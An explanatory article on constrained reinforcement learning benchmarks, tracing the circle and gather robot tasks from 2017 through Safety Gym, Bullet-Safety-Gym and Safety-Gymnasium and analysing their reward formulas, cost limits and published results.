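# Constrained-control benchmarks from the circle and gather tasks to Safety-Gymnasium

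## Constrained reinforcement learning and what a benchmark for it contains

Constrained-control benchmarks are sets of simulated robot tasks that researchers use to compare learning algorithms on how well a robot does its job and how often it does something unsafe. The software gives the learning program one number, the reward, for progress on the task and another, the cost, for unsafe behaviour. The program has to collect as much reward as it can while keeping the cost under a limit that a person sets. Researchers call this constrained reinforcement learning. The best-known benchmarks for it are Safety Gym, which the AI company OpenAI released in 2019, and Safety-Gymnasium, which a group at Peking University published in 2023. Some of their tasks go back to a 2017 paper on a single algorithm.

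### A robot, a reward and a cost

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. For example, a small two-wheeled robot on a flat floor in a simulator should reach a green circle and stay off a few blue patches. The program that controls the robot is called the agent. At each time step, the agent receives the robot's sensor readings and sends a command to each wheel. The simulator then computes the robot's new position and returns a reward, such as a small positive number for getting closer to the circle and a larger one for reaching it.

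The policy is the rule that turns sensor readings into commands. In this field it is nearly always a neural network, often a small one, and it usually gives probabilities over commands, so the robot keeps trying slightly different ones. An episode is one run from a fresh start to a stopping point, for instance after 1,000 time steps, and the return is the total reward from one episode. Training means running thousands of episodes and adjusting the network to make commands that led to high returns more likely.

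Nothing so far keeps the robot off the blue patches. If the quickest way to the circle crosses one, an agent that maximises return will learn to drive over it. So the simulator also returns a cost, which is 1 for every time step the robot spends on a patch and 0 otherwise. The total cost over an episode is the number of unsafe steps.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, with no further memory of the past. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, the paper behind the 2017 tasks, follow a 1999 book by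 Eitan Altman in adding one or more cost functions to this model, each with its own limit. With a single cost the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big]\le d .$$

Here π is the policy, r and c are the reward and the cost at time step t, T is the last step of the episode, d is the cost limit, and 𝔼 is the average over many episodes. The problem is to find the policy with the highest expected return among all policies whose expected total cost is at most d.

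*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2019 paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei that introduced Safety Gym, uses that form in its experiments. It sets d to 25 in episodes of 1,000 steps, so a policy may be unsafe 2.5% of the time. Achiam and colleagues define both totals with a discount, which reduces the weight of each successive step by a constant factor. Their factor is 0.995, so a cost 500 steps away counts for about 8% of an immediate one. The same d can therefore mean different things in two papers.

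Because the constraint applies to expected cost, a policy can satisfy it and still exceed the limit in some episodes. Suppose the wheeled robot has two routes. The short one crosses a patch, for a return of 20 and a cost of 100. The long one goes around the patch, for a return of 10 and a cost of 0. With a limit of 25, the best policy takes the short route in a quarter of episodes and the long route in the rest. Its expected return is 12.5 and its expected cost is exactly 25, so it satisfies the constraint as defined above, even though each short-route episode has a cost four times the limit.

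Anyone who finds that unacceptable needs a different constraint. Ray and colleagues list limits on the probability of a high total, limits on the average over the worst fraction of episodes, and separate limits for each state. Most benchmarks still limit the expected total.

### Why not simply subtract the cost?

A simple way to combine reward and cost is to multiply the cost by a fixed penalty, subtract the result from the reward, and use ordinary reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced the suite, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the developer fixes the fine in advance and trips pay well enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly.

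The developer should therefore set a higher penalty, but no formula converts the acceptable number of collisions into the right penalty before training. The right penalty depends on how much reward the agent can gain by being unsafe, which nobody knows until an agent has learned the task. This is Ray and colleagues' main argument against a single reward. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. Achiam and colleagues had already seen this change in 2017 between penalties of 1 and 5. Ray and colleagues add that even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does not enforce the limit during training.

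The two-route robot shows that tuning the penalty carefully may not be enough. With a penalty of 0.09 per unsafe step, the short route is worth 20 − 9 = 11, more than the long route's 10, so the robot always crosses the patch. With a penalty of 0.11, the short route is worth only 9, so the robot never crosses it. At exactly 0.10 the two routes tie, as does every mixture of them, so no penalty singles out the policy that meets the limit with the highest return.

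Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove a similar result for a small non-convex problem, where every penalty either breaks the constraint or overshoots it at a large loss. They also tested an ordinary classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed penalties, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit the target. When the penalty adjusted during training, 15 of the 20 adjustment speeds they tried hit it. They concede that a finer search might well have found a fixed penalty that worked, but each attempt takes a full training run.

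In *CRAX*, a newer suite of robot tasks that runs on graphics processors, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) also trained one agent on reward minus cost and another with a self-adjusting penalty, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. On the easiest level, each agent stayed under the cost limit in seven of the eight tasks. On the hardest, the first agent did so in two tasks and the second in all eight, though the second earned rather low rewards and hardly solved the tasks. The same trade-off between reward and cost thus worked on most of the easy versions but failed on most of the hard ones, as one would expect if the right penalty depends on the task.

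Fixed penalties can be appropriate, and Ramirez and colleagues recommend them where the quantity is a preference with no clear threshold. A more serious objection to constraints is that someone still has to write a cost function, and a badly written one produces an unsafe agent with no recorded violations. Ray and colleagues reply that people can teach a cost function by example, as they can a reward, and that a rule such as not hitting humans carries over from one job to the next. That seems right, but these benchmarks cannot test it, because they treat the cost function as correct by definition and measure only whether an algorithm can keep to the limit.

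### How the algorithms try to hold the limit

Two of the standard algorithms ignore cost. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO, 2015) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO, 2017) are general-purpose methods that improve a policy in small steps, because one bad update can ruin a neural network policy. TRPO limits how far the new policy's action probabilities may move, on average, from the old ones. PPO gets a similar effect with less computation by removing the incentive to move any probability outside a narrow band around its old value. Benchmark designers run both as reference points. If TRPO incurs almost no cost, the environment is safe by default and does not test safety. TRPO's return also serves as a rough ceiling, and *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) uses it to estimate the return achievable when safety is ignored.

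A Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty during training. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm compares the average cost with the limit. It raises the penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier) if the cost is too high and lowers it if the cost is below the limit. In OpenAI's example, the developer picks the acceptable collision rate and the penalty rises until the car meets it. TRPO and PPO with this addition are called TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, and Achiam and colleagues call their own version primal-dual optimization. The method's weakness is that the weight changes gradually, so an agent that suddenly discovers an unsafe way to earn more reward can run far over the limit before the weight catches up, and the weight may then climb too high. The speed of adjustment also has to be tuned, although a poor choice makes the algorithm solve the intended problem badly, while a poor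 fixed penalty changes the problem itself. Researchers are still working on the oscillation caused by the delayed adjustment. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) borrows a technique from control engineering that estimates disturbances and compensates for them.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm of the 2017 paper, in effect works out the correct penalty weight from scratch at every update instead of carrying one over. It uses fresh data from the current policy to predict how a small change would affect both return and cost. Among the changes inside TRPO's cap, it then takes the one with the best predicted return whose predicted cost stays within the limit. If no small change would satisfy the limit, CPO ignores the reward for that update and takes a step that only reduces cost. Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far one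 idealised update can overshoot the limit, which is why they speak of near-constraint satisfaction throughout training. The working algorithm only approximates that update, and its predictions are accurate only close to the current policy.

All of these remain in use. *SB-TRPO* (2025) has CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian among the baselines for a new method on Safety-Gymnasium.

### The parts of a benchmark

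An algorithm needs something to run on, and two suites that look alike can differ in any of these parts:

- The task, which determines what earns reward: reaching a series of goals, running in a circle, keeping a drone on a path.
- The robot. A point that turns and drives forward has two controls. A four-legged "ant" has eight and must learn to walk before it can get anywhere, so a poor score with the ant may reflect trouble with walking more than trouble with the limit.
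- The unsafe elements that produce cost. Some are solid, like pillars. Others are zones the robot can pass straight through, and a speed limit can serve as well.
- The physics engine, the program that computes motion and collisions. The main ones here are MuJoCo and Bullet, the latter usually through its Python version, PyBullet. The engine also affects who can use a suite for free and whether it still installs a few years on.
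- The programming interface between agent and environment. OpenAI's Gym set the pattern: the agent submits an action and gets back an observation, a reward, a flag for the end of the episode and a dictionary of extra information. Gym has no place of its own for a cost, so the designers of each suite had to find one.
- The cost limit. Ray and colleagues leave it out of the environments, as a choice for the person who designs the system, and use 25 in their own experiments.
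- The scoring rule, which settles how to rank a high-earning agent against a safer one, and whether unsafe steps during training count or only those of the finished policy.

### Five suites, 2017 to 2023

Later suites did not always build on earlier ones. Safety Gym introduced new tasks and kept a version of the 2017 circle task only for debugging. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) came from control engineering and built *safe-control-gym* to compare learned controllers with classical ones. Its constraints must hold at every time step, rather than limit an expected total.

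Gronauer collected the tasks in Bullet-Safety-Gym from several papers. Circle and Gather follow the 2017 experiments, Reach comes from Safety Gym, and Run comes from a third source. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) calls the suite a variant of Safety Gym, which is fair for the general design, but of the four tasks only Reach comes from Safety Gym.

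*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest case of direct descent. It keeps Safety Gym's three robots and main tasks but replaces mujoco-py, the unmaintained library that connected Safety Gym to MuJoCo. It also includes a version of the Circle task from 2017. Tomilin and colleagues describe Safety-Gymnasium as the most widely used benchmark of its kind in 2026, and they adapted several of its tasks for CRAX.

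| Year | Suite | Contents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Circle and gather tasks | Two tasks for a point mass, an ant and a humanoid (circle only), run in the Berkeley framework rllab | Achiam and colleagues |
| 2019 | Safety Gym | Three robots and three tasks in MuJoCo; 18 environments with constraints and 9 without | Ray and colleagues |
| 2021 | safe-control-gym | A cart-pole and two simplified quadrotors in Bullet, with stabilisation and path-following tasks | Yuan and colleagues |
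| 2022 | Bullet-Safety-Gym | Four robots and four tasks in PyBullet; 16 environments | Gronauer |
| 2023 | Safety-Gymnasium | Safety Gym's tasks on current MuJoCo, plus speed-limit, camera-based and multi-agent tasks | Ji and colleagues |

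## The circle and gather tasks of 2017 and their later versions

The gather task descends from Locomotion + Food Collection, which did not test safety. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016) published that earlier task in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, as one of 31 simulated control tasks released with rllab, the software that ran them. In most of the tasks, the agent controls a swinging pole or makes a robot run forward as fast as it can. Locomotion + Food Collection is one of a few that combine two skills that work on different time scales. The agent has to coordinate the robot's joints at every step and decide, much less often, where the robot should go.

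### Food and bombs in rllab

The robot is either a swimmer, which moves by bending its jointed body, or a four-legged ant. It has to collect food and avoid bombs inside a limited area, using range sensors that detect nearby food and bombs. The robot gets a positive reward for reaching food and a negative one for reaching a bomb.

In this version, hitting a bomb only lowers the agent's reward, and collecting enough food can make up for the loss. This suits a test of whether an agent can walk and plan at the same time, because the bombs make the choice of route matter. But the task sets no limit on hitting bombs, so it cannot show whether an algorithm keeps to one.

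Achiam and colleagues moved the bombs from the reward to a separate cost. Each bomb adds 1 to that cost, so the agent can no longer make up for hitting one by collecting food. They also changed the food to green apples and replaced the swimmer with a point mass, a much simpler robot.

Achiam, Held and colleagues ran these experiments in rllab and released their code as a module that users add to an existing copy of the framework. The instructions include one example, which trains CPO on gather with the point mass. The release consisted of an algorithm and its experiments, and later designers who wanted circle or gather on other software had to rebuild the tasks. The rebuilt versions share names and a general idea with the originals but differ in rewards, boundaries, episode lengths and limits.

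### Five pairs of robot and task

The circle task has no ancestor in the 2016 collection, where the locomotion tasks reward running forward. Achiam and colleagues in effect bent the running track into a ring and declared most of the ring off limits. They trained three robots:

| Robot | Numbers in the state | Numbers in the action | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 9 | 2 | Circle, gather |
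| Ant | 32 | 8 | Circle, gather |
| Humanoid | 102 | 10 | Circle |

That makes five pairs: Point-Circle, Ant-Circle, Humanoid-Circle, Point-Gather and Ant-Gather. They did not train the humanoid on gather.

### The circle formulas

In circle, the agent earns reward for running round a wide circle and has to stay inside a strip much narrower than the circle. Achiam and colleagues define the reward R and the cost C at each step as

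$$R=\frac{v\cdot[-y,\,x]}{1+\big|\sqrt{x^2+y^2}-d\,\big|}\,,\qquad C=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |x|>x_{\lim}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The robot is at (x, y), the circle is centred at (0, 0), and v is the robot's velocity. Here d is the radius of the target circle, although the same paper also uses d for the cost limit.

The numerator is the dot product of the velocity with [−y, x], which is the robot's position vector rotated 90° anticlockwise. At (15, 0), that vector is [0, 15], so moving up earns positive reward, moving down earns negative reward, and moving directly towards or away from the centre earns none. The robot therefore has to run anticlockwise to earn reward. The vector also gets longer with distance from the centre, so the same anticlockwise speed gives a larger numerator further out. The denominator is 1 on the target circle and grows by 1 for every unit of distance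 from it, inwards or outwards.

The cost depends only on the robot's x-coordinate, so the safe area is a vertical strip with no top or bottom. The strip has no physical walls at its edges, so a robot that ignores the cost runs straight across them without slowing down. The panels in the paper's pictures only mark where the cost starts.

The paper sets the radius, the half-width of the strip, the episode length and the cost limit. The three middle rows of this table follow from the formulas.

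| | Point mass | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius of the target circle (d) | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Half-width of the safe strip (x_lim) | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Share of the circle outside the strip | 89% | 81% | 84% |
| Reward at unit speed on the circle | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Reward at unit speed, moving up at (x_lim, 0) | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Steps per episode | 50–65 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Cost limit | 5 | 10 | 10 |

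The point mass's target circle is about 94 units around. The strip runs from x = −2.5 to x = 2.5, so it contains only two arcs of the circle, one at the top and one at the bottom, each about 5 units long. On the remaining 89% of the circle, the robot incurs a cost of 1 per step. A robot moving at unit speed on the circle earns a reward of 15 ÷ 1 = 15 per step. At the same speed at (2.5, 0), halfway up the right-hand edge of the strip, the numerator is 2.5 and the denominator is 1 + 12.5, so the reward is about 0.19, or 1/81 as much.

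### Why the safe path is mostly straight

The edges of the strip cross the circle at four points, which Achiam and colleagues label A, B, C and D in a figure. They state that the best path under the constraint follows the line segments AD and BC, the parts of the two edges inside the circle.

A robot that goes round anticlockwise without leaving the strip has to climb from the bottom arc to the top arc on the right and descend on the left. When it climbs a vertical line at distance x from the middle, the numerator of the reward formula is x times its speed at every height, so the reward is zero on the middle line. Moving outwards increases the numerator and also reduces the denominator, because it brings the robot closer to the target circle. The reward therefore grows all the way to the edge. So the robot should climb along the right-hand edge, cross to the left on the top arc, descend along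 the left-hand edge and cross back on the bottom arc. On each straight segment, the reward is 0.19 in the middle and 2.5 at the ends.

With the point-mass settings, one such round trip is about 69 units long and yields a reward of about 179, including 151 from the two short arcs. At unit speed, that is 2.6 per step, compared with 15 for a robot that ignores the strip. Reward and cost therefore conflict severely, as they must in a test of constrained learning.

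Under the reward formula, a robot that could turn on the spot without losing speed would earn more by looping near the top of the circle than by going round the centre. It would cross the arc from right to left, drop about 3 units, go back to the right, climb and start again. The return leg runs clockwise and earns negative reward, but the loss is small because the leg lies far enough inside the circle for the denominator to be about 4. The loop is about 16 units long and earns about 67, or 4.3 per step. A robot with momentum would lose time at every corner, and a learning agent may never find this loop. Still, a high return in circle does not prove that the robot is going round the centre.

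### How strict the circle limits are

The 2017 limits of 5 and 10 apply to discounted cost, in which late violations count for less, so they are less strict than they look next to the limit of 25 that later suites use. If unsafe steps fall evenly over the ant's 500 steps, each one counts for about 0.37 on average, and a limit of 10 allows about 27 of them, or 5.4% of the episode. This is about as strict as allowing 25 undiscounted unsafe steps in 500. For the humanoid, with 1,000 steps, a limit of 10 allows about 50 unsafe steps. The point mass may spend about 6 of its 50 to 65 steps outside the strip.

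The constrained algorithms in these experiments used a larger cost than C. Achiam and colleagues added the estimated probability that the robot would enter the unsafe area within the next 5 steps for the point mass, or the next 20 for the ant and the humanoid. A small neural network learned to predict this probability during training. With this addition, which they call cost shaping, a robot moving fast along the edge of the strip, where the reward is highest, incurs cost before it crosses the edge.

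For circle, the main learning curves in the 2017 paper plot the larger, shaped cost, so they do not show the number of unsafe steps. A separate comparison using the plain cost shows that CPO nearly satisfied the limit without the extra term and did better with it. Gronauer left cost shaping out of CPO for Bullet-Safety-Gym, as Ray and colleagues had done for Safety Gym, so CPO in those suites is a slightly different algorithm from CPO in the 2017 curves.

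### Apples, bombs and a limit of 0.1

The gather tasks need no formula for movement, because only contact with objects matters. Touching an apple earns a reward of 10, and touching a bomb incurs a cost of 1. Point-Gather episodes last 15 steps and start with two apples and eight bombs, so the return cannot exceed 20. Ant-Gather episodes last up to 500 steps and start with eight apples and eight bombs, so the return cannot exceed 80. The ant also receives a reward of −10 for falling over, which ends the episode. Achiam and colleagues thus included falls in the reward and only bombs in the cost, although a fall could well damage a real robot and could reasonably have been treated as a cost.

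The cost limit is 0.1 for the point mass and 0.2 for the ant. Ignoring the discount, the limit applies to the average number of bombs touched per episode, so 0.1 allows one bomb in ten episodes. It would also allow a policy that touches no bombs in 79 of 80 episodes and all eight in the other.

Discounting hardly matters over 15 steps, because a bomb on the last step still counts for 0.93, but it matters a great deal over the ant's 500 steps. If the ant's collisions are spread evenly over the episode, a limit of 0.2 allows about 0.54 bombs per episode. If they all came at the very end, where each counts for only 0.08, the ant could touch two bombs per episode and still satisfy the constraint.

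Cost shaping works poorly when costs are this rare. At full weight, a predicted risk of 5% per step would use up the ant's limit in four steps, which is probably why Achiam and colleagues reduced the weight of the extra term to 0.01 in Ant-Gather. They omitted the term in Point-Gather because the episodes are so short.

### Circle in Safety Gym and Bullet-Safety-Gym

Joshua Achiam co-wrote both the CPO paper and the Safety Gym paper, but in Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues kept circle only as a debug task. The other two debug tasks are running as far as possible along one axis and travelling upwards. They describe circle as similar to the 2017 version, but none of their benchmark environments uses it, so it has no baseline scores or recommended limit.

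One likely reason is that the target and the edges of the strip in the 2017 circle task are in the same place in every episode, so an agent can succeed by memorising one path. To prevent this, Ray and colleagues rearrange the objects in every benchmark environment at the start of each episode.

Gronauer made circle a full task again in 2022, for four robots: a ball, a car, a drone and an ant. The reward grows with the robot's speed and its closeness to the circle, and the robot incurs cost when it is outside a safety zone between two yellow boundaries. The cost limit is 25 per episode for every robot, but episodes last 250 steps for the ball, 500 for the car and the drone, and 1,000 for the ant. The ball may therefore spend 10% of its time outside the zone, the car and the drone 5%, and the ant 2.5%.

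Gronauer describes the direction of travel as clockwise but cites the CPO paper, whose formula rewards anticlockwise motion. This may be a mistake in the description. If the software does reward clockwise motion, the task is a mirror image of the original and is just as hard for a robot that turns equally well both ways. But a policy trained on one version would earn negative reward on the other, so anyone reusing a trained policy would need to check the direction first.

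The placement of the boundaries probably matters more. Gronauer also trained TRPO, which ignores cost, and reports its final cost as a multiple of the limit: 3.19 for the ball, 5.49 for the car, 5.10 for the drone and 11.8 for the ant. Multiplying these figures by the limit of 25 and dividing by the episode length shows that the robots were outside the zone 26% to 32% of the time. A robot running steadily round one of the 2017 circles would be outside 81% to 89% of the time. The time taken to reach the circle explains some of the difference, but hardly all of it over 1,000 steps, so the zone in Bullet-Safety-Gym must be much wider relative to its circle.

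A wider safe zone reduces the conflict between reward and safety. TRPO-Lagrangian kept between 74% and 96% of TRPO's return in these four environments while staying within the limit. On the 2017 point-mass circle, the safe round trip earns about 17% of what an unconstrained robot earns at the same speed. Staying within the limit with little loss of reward is therefore a greater achievement in the older geometry than in the newer one.

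### Circle in Safety-Gymnasium

Ji and colleagues also report scores for circle, which has three levels in their suite. Level 0 has no cost, level 1 adds two boundaries called sigwalls, and level 2 has four. They describe the sigwalls as visual representations of solid walls, but a robot can pass through them, as in 2017, and only incurs a cost. The suite's documentation credits the idea to Humanoid-Circle, although none of the five robots with published circle scores is a humanoid. The five are a point, a car, a racecar, an ant and a four-legged robot called Doggo.

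The extra pair of sigwalls changes the task more than the documentation's word "stricter" suggests. On the 2017 safe path, most of the reward comes from the short arcs at the top and bottom of the circle. If the extra sigwalls are inside the circle, they put those arcs off limits too.

The paper and the documentation disagree about the reward. In an appendix, Ji and colleagues repeat the 2017 formula unchanged. Safety-Gymnasium's *Circle*, the documentation page for the task, divides the same expression by the robot's distance from the centre:

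$$R=\frac{1}{1+\big|\sqrt{x^2+y^2}-d\,\big|}\cdot\frac{v\cdot[-y,\,x]}{\sqrt{x^2+y^2}}$$

The second factor is now the robot's speed around the centre, still measured anticlockwise, and it no longer grows with distance from the centre. With the 2017 point-mass settings, the reward for moving at unit speed on the circle would be 1 instead of 15, and the reward for moving at unit speed up the edge of the strip at (2.5, 0) would be 0.07 instead of 0.19. The reward on the circle would therefore be 13.5 times the reward at that spot, down from 81 times. Even a robot running in tiny rings around the centre would get about 0.06 per step, compared with almost nothing under the original formula. The change makes staying near the middle, which is safe, relatively more attractive.

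The documentation is probably the better guide to the software. The appendix also repeats the 2017 cost formula, which depends on x alone and cannot describe a level with boundaries on four sides. It repeats the remark about the segments AD and BC too, which does not fit four boundaries either. Ji and colleagues seem to have copied the description from the older paper without adapting it.

According to the documentation, the robot starts at a random spot in a small square around the centre, facing in a random direction, and an episode ends after 500 steps. The task-specific observations are 16 simulated lidar readings of the circle. The agent gets no lidar readings of the sigwalls, so it has to work out where the boundaries are from the circle's position and its own sensors.

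### What the published costs reveal

Ji and colleagues write in the Safety-Gymnasium paper that crossing a sigwall from the inside to the outside incurs cost, which could mean 1 per crossing or 1 for every step spent outside. With two sigwalls, plain PPO has an average cost of 203 with the point and 209 with the car. No robot trying to run in a circle would leave the safe area 200 times in 500 steps, so the cost must count steps outside, as it did in 2017.

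If each step costs at most 1, a 500-step episode can cost at most 500. But with four sigwalls, PPO's average cost is 736 for the ant and 831 for the racecar. The simplest explanation is that these robots ran for 1,000 steps. This fits the two-sigwall results well, where the ant and the racecar have costs of 420 and 397, about double those of the point and the car. Alternatively, each step outside may have cost these robots about twice as much. Either way, a limit of 25 was roughly twice as strict for the ant and the racecar as for the point and the car.

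Episode lengths may also differ between algorithms on the same robot. With the point robot and two sigwalls, CPO has a return of 92 and PPO 55, although PPO can ignore the boundaries. CPO could have learned to run better, but longer episodes for CPO would also produce a higher return.

| Circle | 2017 experiments | Bullet-Safety-Gym | Safety-Gymnasium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | Point mass, ant, humanoid | Ball, car, drone, ant | Point, car, racecar, ant, Doggo |
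| Direction rewarded | Anticlockwise | Clockwise, as described | Anticlockwise |
| Boundaries | Two | Two | None, two or four |
| Steps per episode | 50–65, 500, 1,000 | 250, 500, 500, 1,000 | 500, as documented |
| Cost limit | 5, 10, 10, discounted | 25 | 25 |

Returns from different columns are not comparable. The formulas, circles and robot speeds differ, and so does the ant model, whose state has 32 numbers in 2017, 33 in Bullet-Safety-Gym and 40 in Safety-Gymnasium. A ratio, such as a constrained agent's return divided by an unconstrained agent's return on the same version, is somewhat safer to compare. But the ratio still depends on how wide the safe area is, so 75% in one suite may be harder to reach than 90% in another.

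Costs are easier to compare across versions, because every version counts time spent outside a boundary. Dividing the undiscounted cost by the number of steps gives the share of time the robot was unsafe, which means the same thing in every version. The calculation needs the true episode length, which is uncertain for some robots in the Safety-Gymnasium results, and it does not work on the shaped and discounted costs in the main 2017 curves.

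### Gather after 2017

Gather has fewer later versions than circle. Safety Gym does not include it, even for debugging. Its closest equivalent there is the Goal task, in which a robot drives to one target after another around areas it should not enter.

Gronauer revived gather for the same four robots as circle, crediting the task to Duan and colleagues and the cost for bombs to Achiam and colleagues. Agents collect as many green apples as possible and avoid red bombs, receiving reward and cost only on contact. The robots sense nearby objects through 24 simulated laser readings, much like the range sensors of 2016. The package page for Bullet-Safety-Gym still lists gather among its four tasks.

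The cost limit is 0.2 for every robot. The ant had the same limit in 2017, but the new one is much stricter because Gronauer does not discount the total. It allows one bomb in five episodes, while the older limit allowed about one in two. The ant's episodes are also twice as long, so per step it may touch bombs about a fifth as often as the 2017 ant.

Such a low limit makes the constraint hard to measure, let alone satisfy. An algorithm estimates the expected cost from the batch of episodes it has just collected. The batch sizes of Achiam and colleagues and of Gronauer give a rough idea of how many bombs an agent exactly at the limit would touch in one batch, if collisions fall evenly over the episode and no episode ends early:

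| Gather version | Steps per episode | Episodes per batch | Bombs per batch at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass, 2017 | 15 | 3,333 | 345 |
| Ant, 2017 | 500 | 200 | 109 |
| Ball, 2022 | 250 | 128 | 26 |
| Car, 2022 | 500 | 64 | 13 |
| Drone, 2022 | 500 | 128 | 26 |
| Ant, 2022 | 1,000 | 64 | 13 |

If collisions are independent, a count of 345 varies by about 5% from batch to batch by chance, and a count of 13 by about 28%. In the 2022 ant version, an agent that averages exactly the limit will often appear well over or well under it in a single batch. A Lagrangian method then raises or lowers the penalty in response to noise. This may partly explain why Gronauer found TRPO-Lagrangian weaker on gather than on the other tasks, though the apples are also sparse, which makes learning harder in general.

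Ji and colleagues do not include a gather task, and the current Safety-Gymnasium documentation lists only Circle, Goal, Button and Push for navigation. Gather is probably missing because the suite descends from Safety Gym, which had a circle task but no gather task. Ji and colleagues use a cost limit of 25 in all their experiments, so their results do not cover the case gather was suited to testing, in which even one accident per episode is too many.

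## Safety Gym's robots, tasks and hazards

Achiam and colleagues wrote circle and gather to test their own algorithm, and other groups wrote other tasks to test theirs. In 2019, Ray and colleagues complained that papers on safe exploration (learning by trial and error without causing serious harm) used different environments and measures, so nobody could tell which methods were best. Achiam and colleagues had compared curves of expected cost by eye and preferred those with fewer or smaller spikes above the limit. Other groups counted every unsafe state that an agent entered during training. An algorithm that keeps expected cost just under the limit does well on the first measure but may do badly on the second.

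*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) had already introduced a suite of small grid environments for safety problems such as reward gaming and side effects. Only one of these environments tests safe exploration. The suite also hides the score for safe behaviour from its agents, but constrained reinforcement learning algorithms need a cost they can learn from.

Ray and colleagues also objected to environments that hardly change between episodes, such as Atari games and the standard MuJoCo tasks. They therefore randomized Safety Gym's layouts, an idea they took from CoinRun, a 2018 video-game benchmark that generates unlimited new levels.

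Safety Gym's designers expected safe exploration to become a more pressing problem. Most successful agents had trained in simulators, where a crash harms nobody. But people are hard to simulate realistically, so the designers thought that robots meant to work around people would increasingly have to learn in the real world.

### How the builder works

Safety Gym's core program, *engine.py*, builds an environment from settings that specify the robot, the task, the number of unsafe elements of each kind, the sensors, and the rules for placing everything on the floor. By default, the floor is empty except for the robot.

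OpenAI's instructions for the suite include an example in which a car pushes a box to a goal among four hazards and four vases. The user turns on sensors for both but a constraint only for the hazards, so the car can detect the vases and hit them without incurring a cost. Adding an object, letting the robot sense it and assigning a cost to it are three separate settings. This makes the builder flexible, but a user can accidentally create an environment in which the agent incurs costs for hazards it cannot detect.

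Users can also supply their own robot as a MuJoCo model file. Safety Gym comes with three:

- Point moves in a flat plane. One control turns it and the other drives it forwards or backwards. A small square at the front shows which way it is facing and helps it push a box.
- Car has two wheels with separate motors and a third that rolls freely. It needs both motors to drive straight and both to turn, so it is slightly harder to control than Point.
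- Doggo has four legs with three controls each, 12 in total. Ray and colleagues designed it to stay upright and travel a little even under random commands, which gives an untrained agent some movement to learn from.

### Goal, Button and Push

In Goal, the robot drives into a green circle. The circle then jumps to a new random position while everything else stays in place, and the robot heads for it again. With the default settings, the reward at each step is

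$$r_t=(D_{t-1}-D_t)+g_t ,$$

where D is the distance from the robot to the goal in metres, and g is 1 if the robot has just reached the goal and 0 otherwise. The first term makes the reward dense, which means that the agent gets feedback at every step. Over several steps, this term adds up to the net distance gained, so the agent earns nothing by driving back and forth. A user can set it to zero and leave only the reward for reaching the goal.

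The Button task replaces the circle with several fixed buttons, one of which is the current goal. When the robot presses the goal button, the program picks the next goal at random from all the buttons, including the one just pressed. The robot is still touching that button, which is probably no longer the goal, so the program ignores wrong presses for the next ten steps. If the program picks the same button again while the robot is still touching it, the robot earns another reward at the next step without moving.

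In Push, the robot moves a yellow box into the green circle. The agent earns reward for getting closer to the box and for moving the box closer to the goal. Push is hard partly because the robot often has to drive around the box before it can push in the right direction, and the reward for getting closer to the box doesn't encourage this.

The builder also supports three debug tasks, including the version of circle that no benchmark environment uses.

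### Five kinds of unsafe element

The sizes in this table are the defaults in *engine.py*. The cost rules appear in a copy of the program that zifanwu (2024) published in *CAL* alongside a newer algorithm.

| Element | Physical form | When it produces cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Flat circle, 60 cm wide, that the robot can drive through | The robot's centre is inside the circle |
| Vase | Light cube, 20 cm wide, that slides when something hits it | The robot touches it, or it is moving |
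| Pillar | Fixed cylinder, 40 cm wide and 1 m tall | The robot touches it |
| Button | Fixed ball, 20 cm wide | The robot touches a wrong button |
| Gremlin | Cube, 20 cm wide, that circles around a point | The robot touches it |

A hazard is a mark on the floor that doesn't slow the robot, so an agent that ignores cost has no reason to avoid it. Pillars block the robot, so even an agent that ignores cost learns to go around them. Vases have a millionth of the density of water and barely resist the robot, but a vase that keeps sliding after a collision keeps adding cost after the robot has moved on.

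Buttons are awkward because the same button can be a goal at one moment and forbidden the next. Gremlins require timing because each travels around a circle with a radius of 30 cm about once every six simulated seconds, so a path that was clear when the robot set off may be blocked when it arrives. The settings in *engine.py* include a cost for coming within 20 cm of a gremlin, but the cost function in zifanwu's copy never uses it and counts only contact.

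At each step, the program returns one cost for each kind of element with an active constraint, plus a total. In the benchmark environments, each cost, including the total, is either 0 or 1, so a robot that is in two overlapping hazards while touching a gremlin has a total cost of 1 for that step. If the user turns off this 0-or-1 rule, the hazard cost increases as the robot gets closer to the centre of the circle.

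### How pseudo-lidar works

Every robot has an accelerometer, a gyroscope, a magnetometer and a velocity sensor, and robots with joints also sense the joints' positions and speeds. The robots detect objects with what Ray and colleagues call pseudo-lidar, a simplified version of the laser sensors that many self-driving cars use to measure distances. Each kind of object has its own set of readings, so the agent doesn't have to work out whether a nearby object is a vase or a hazard.
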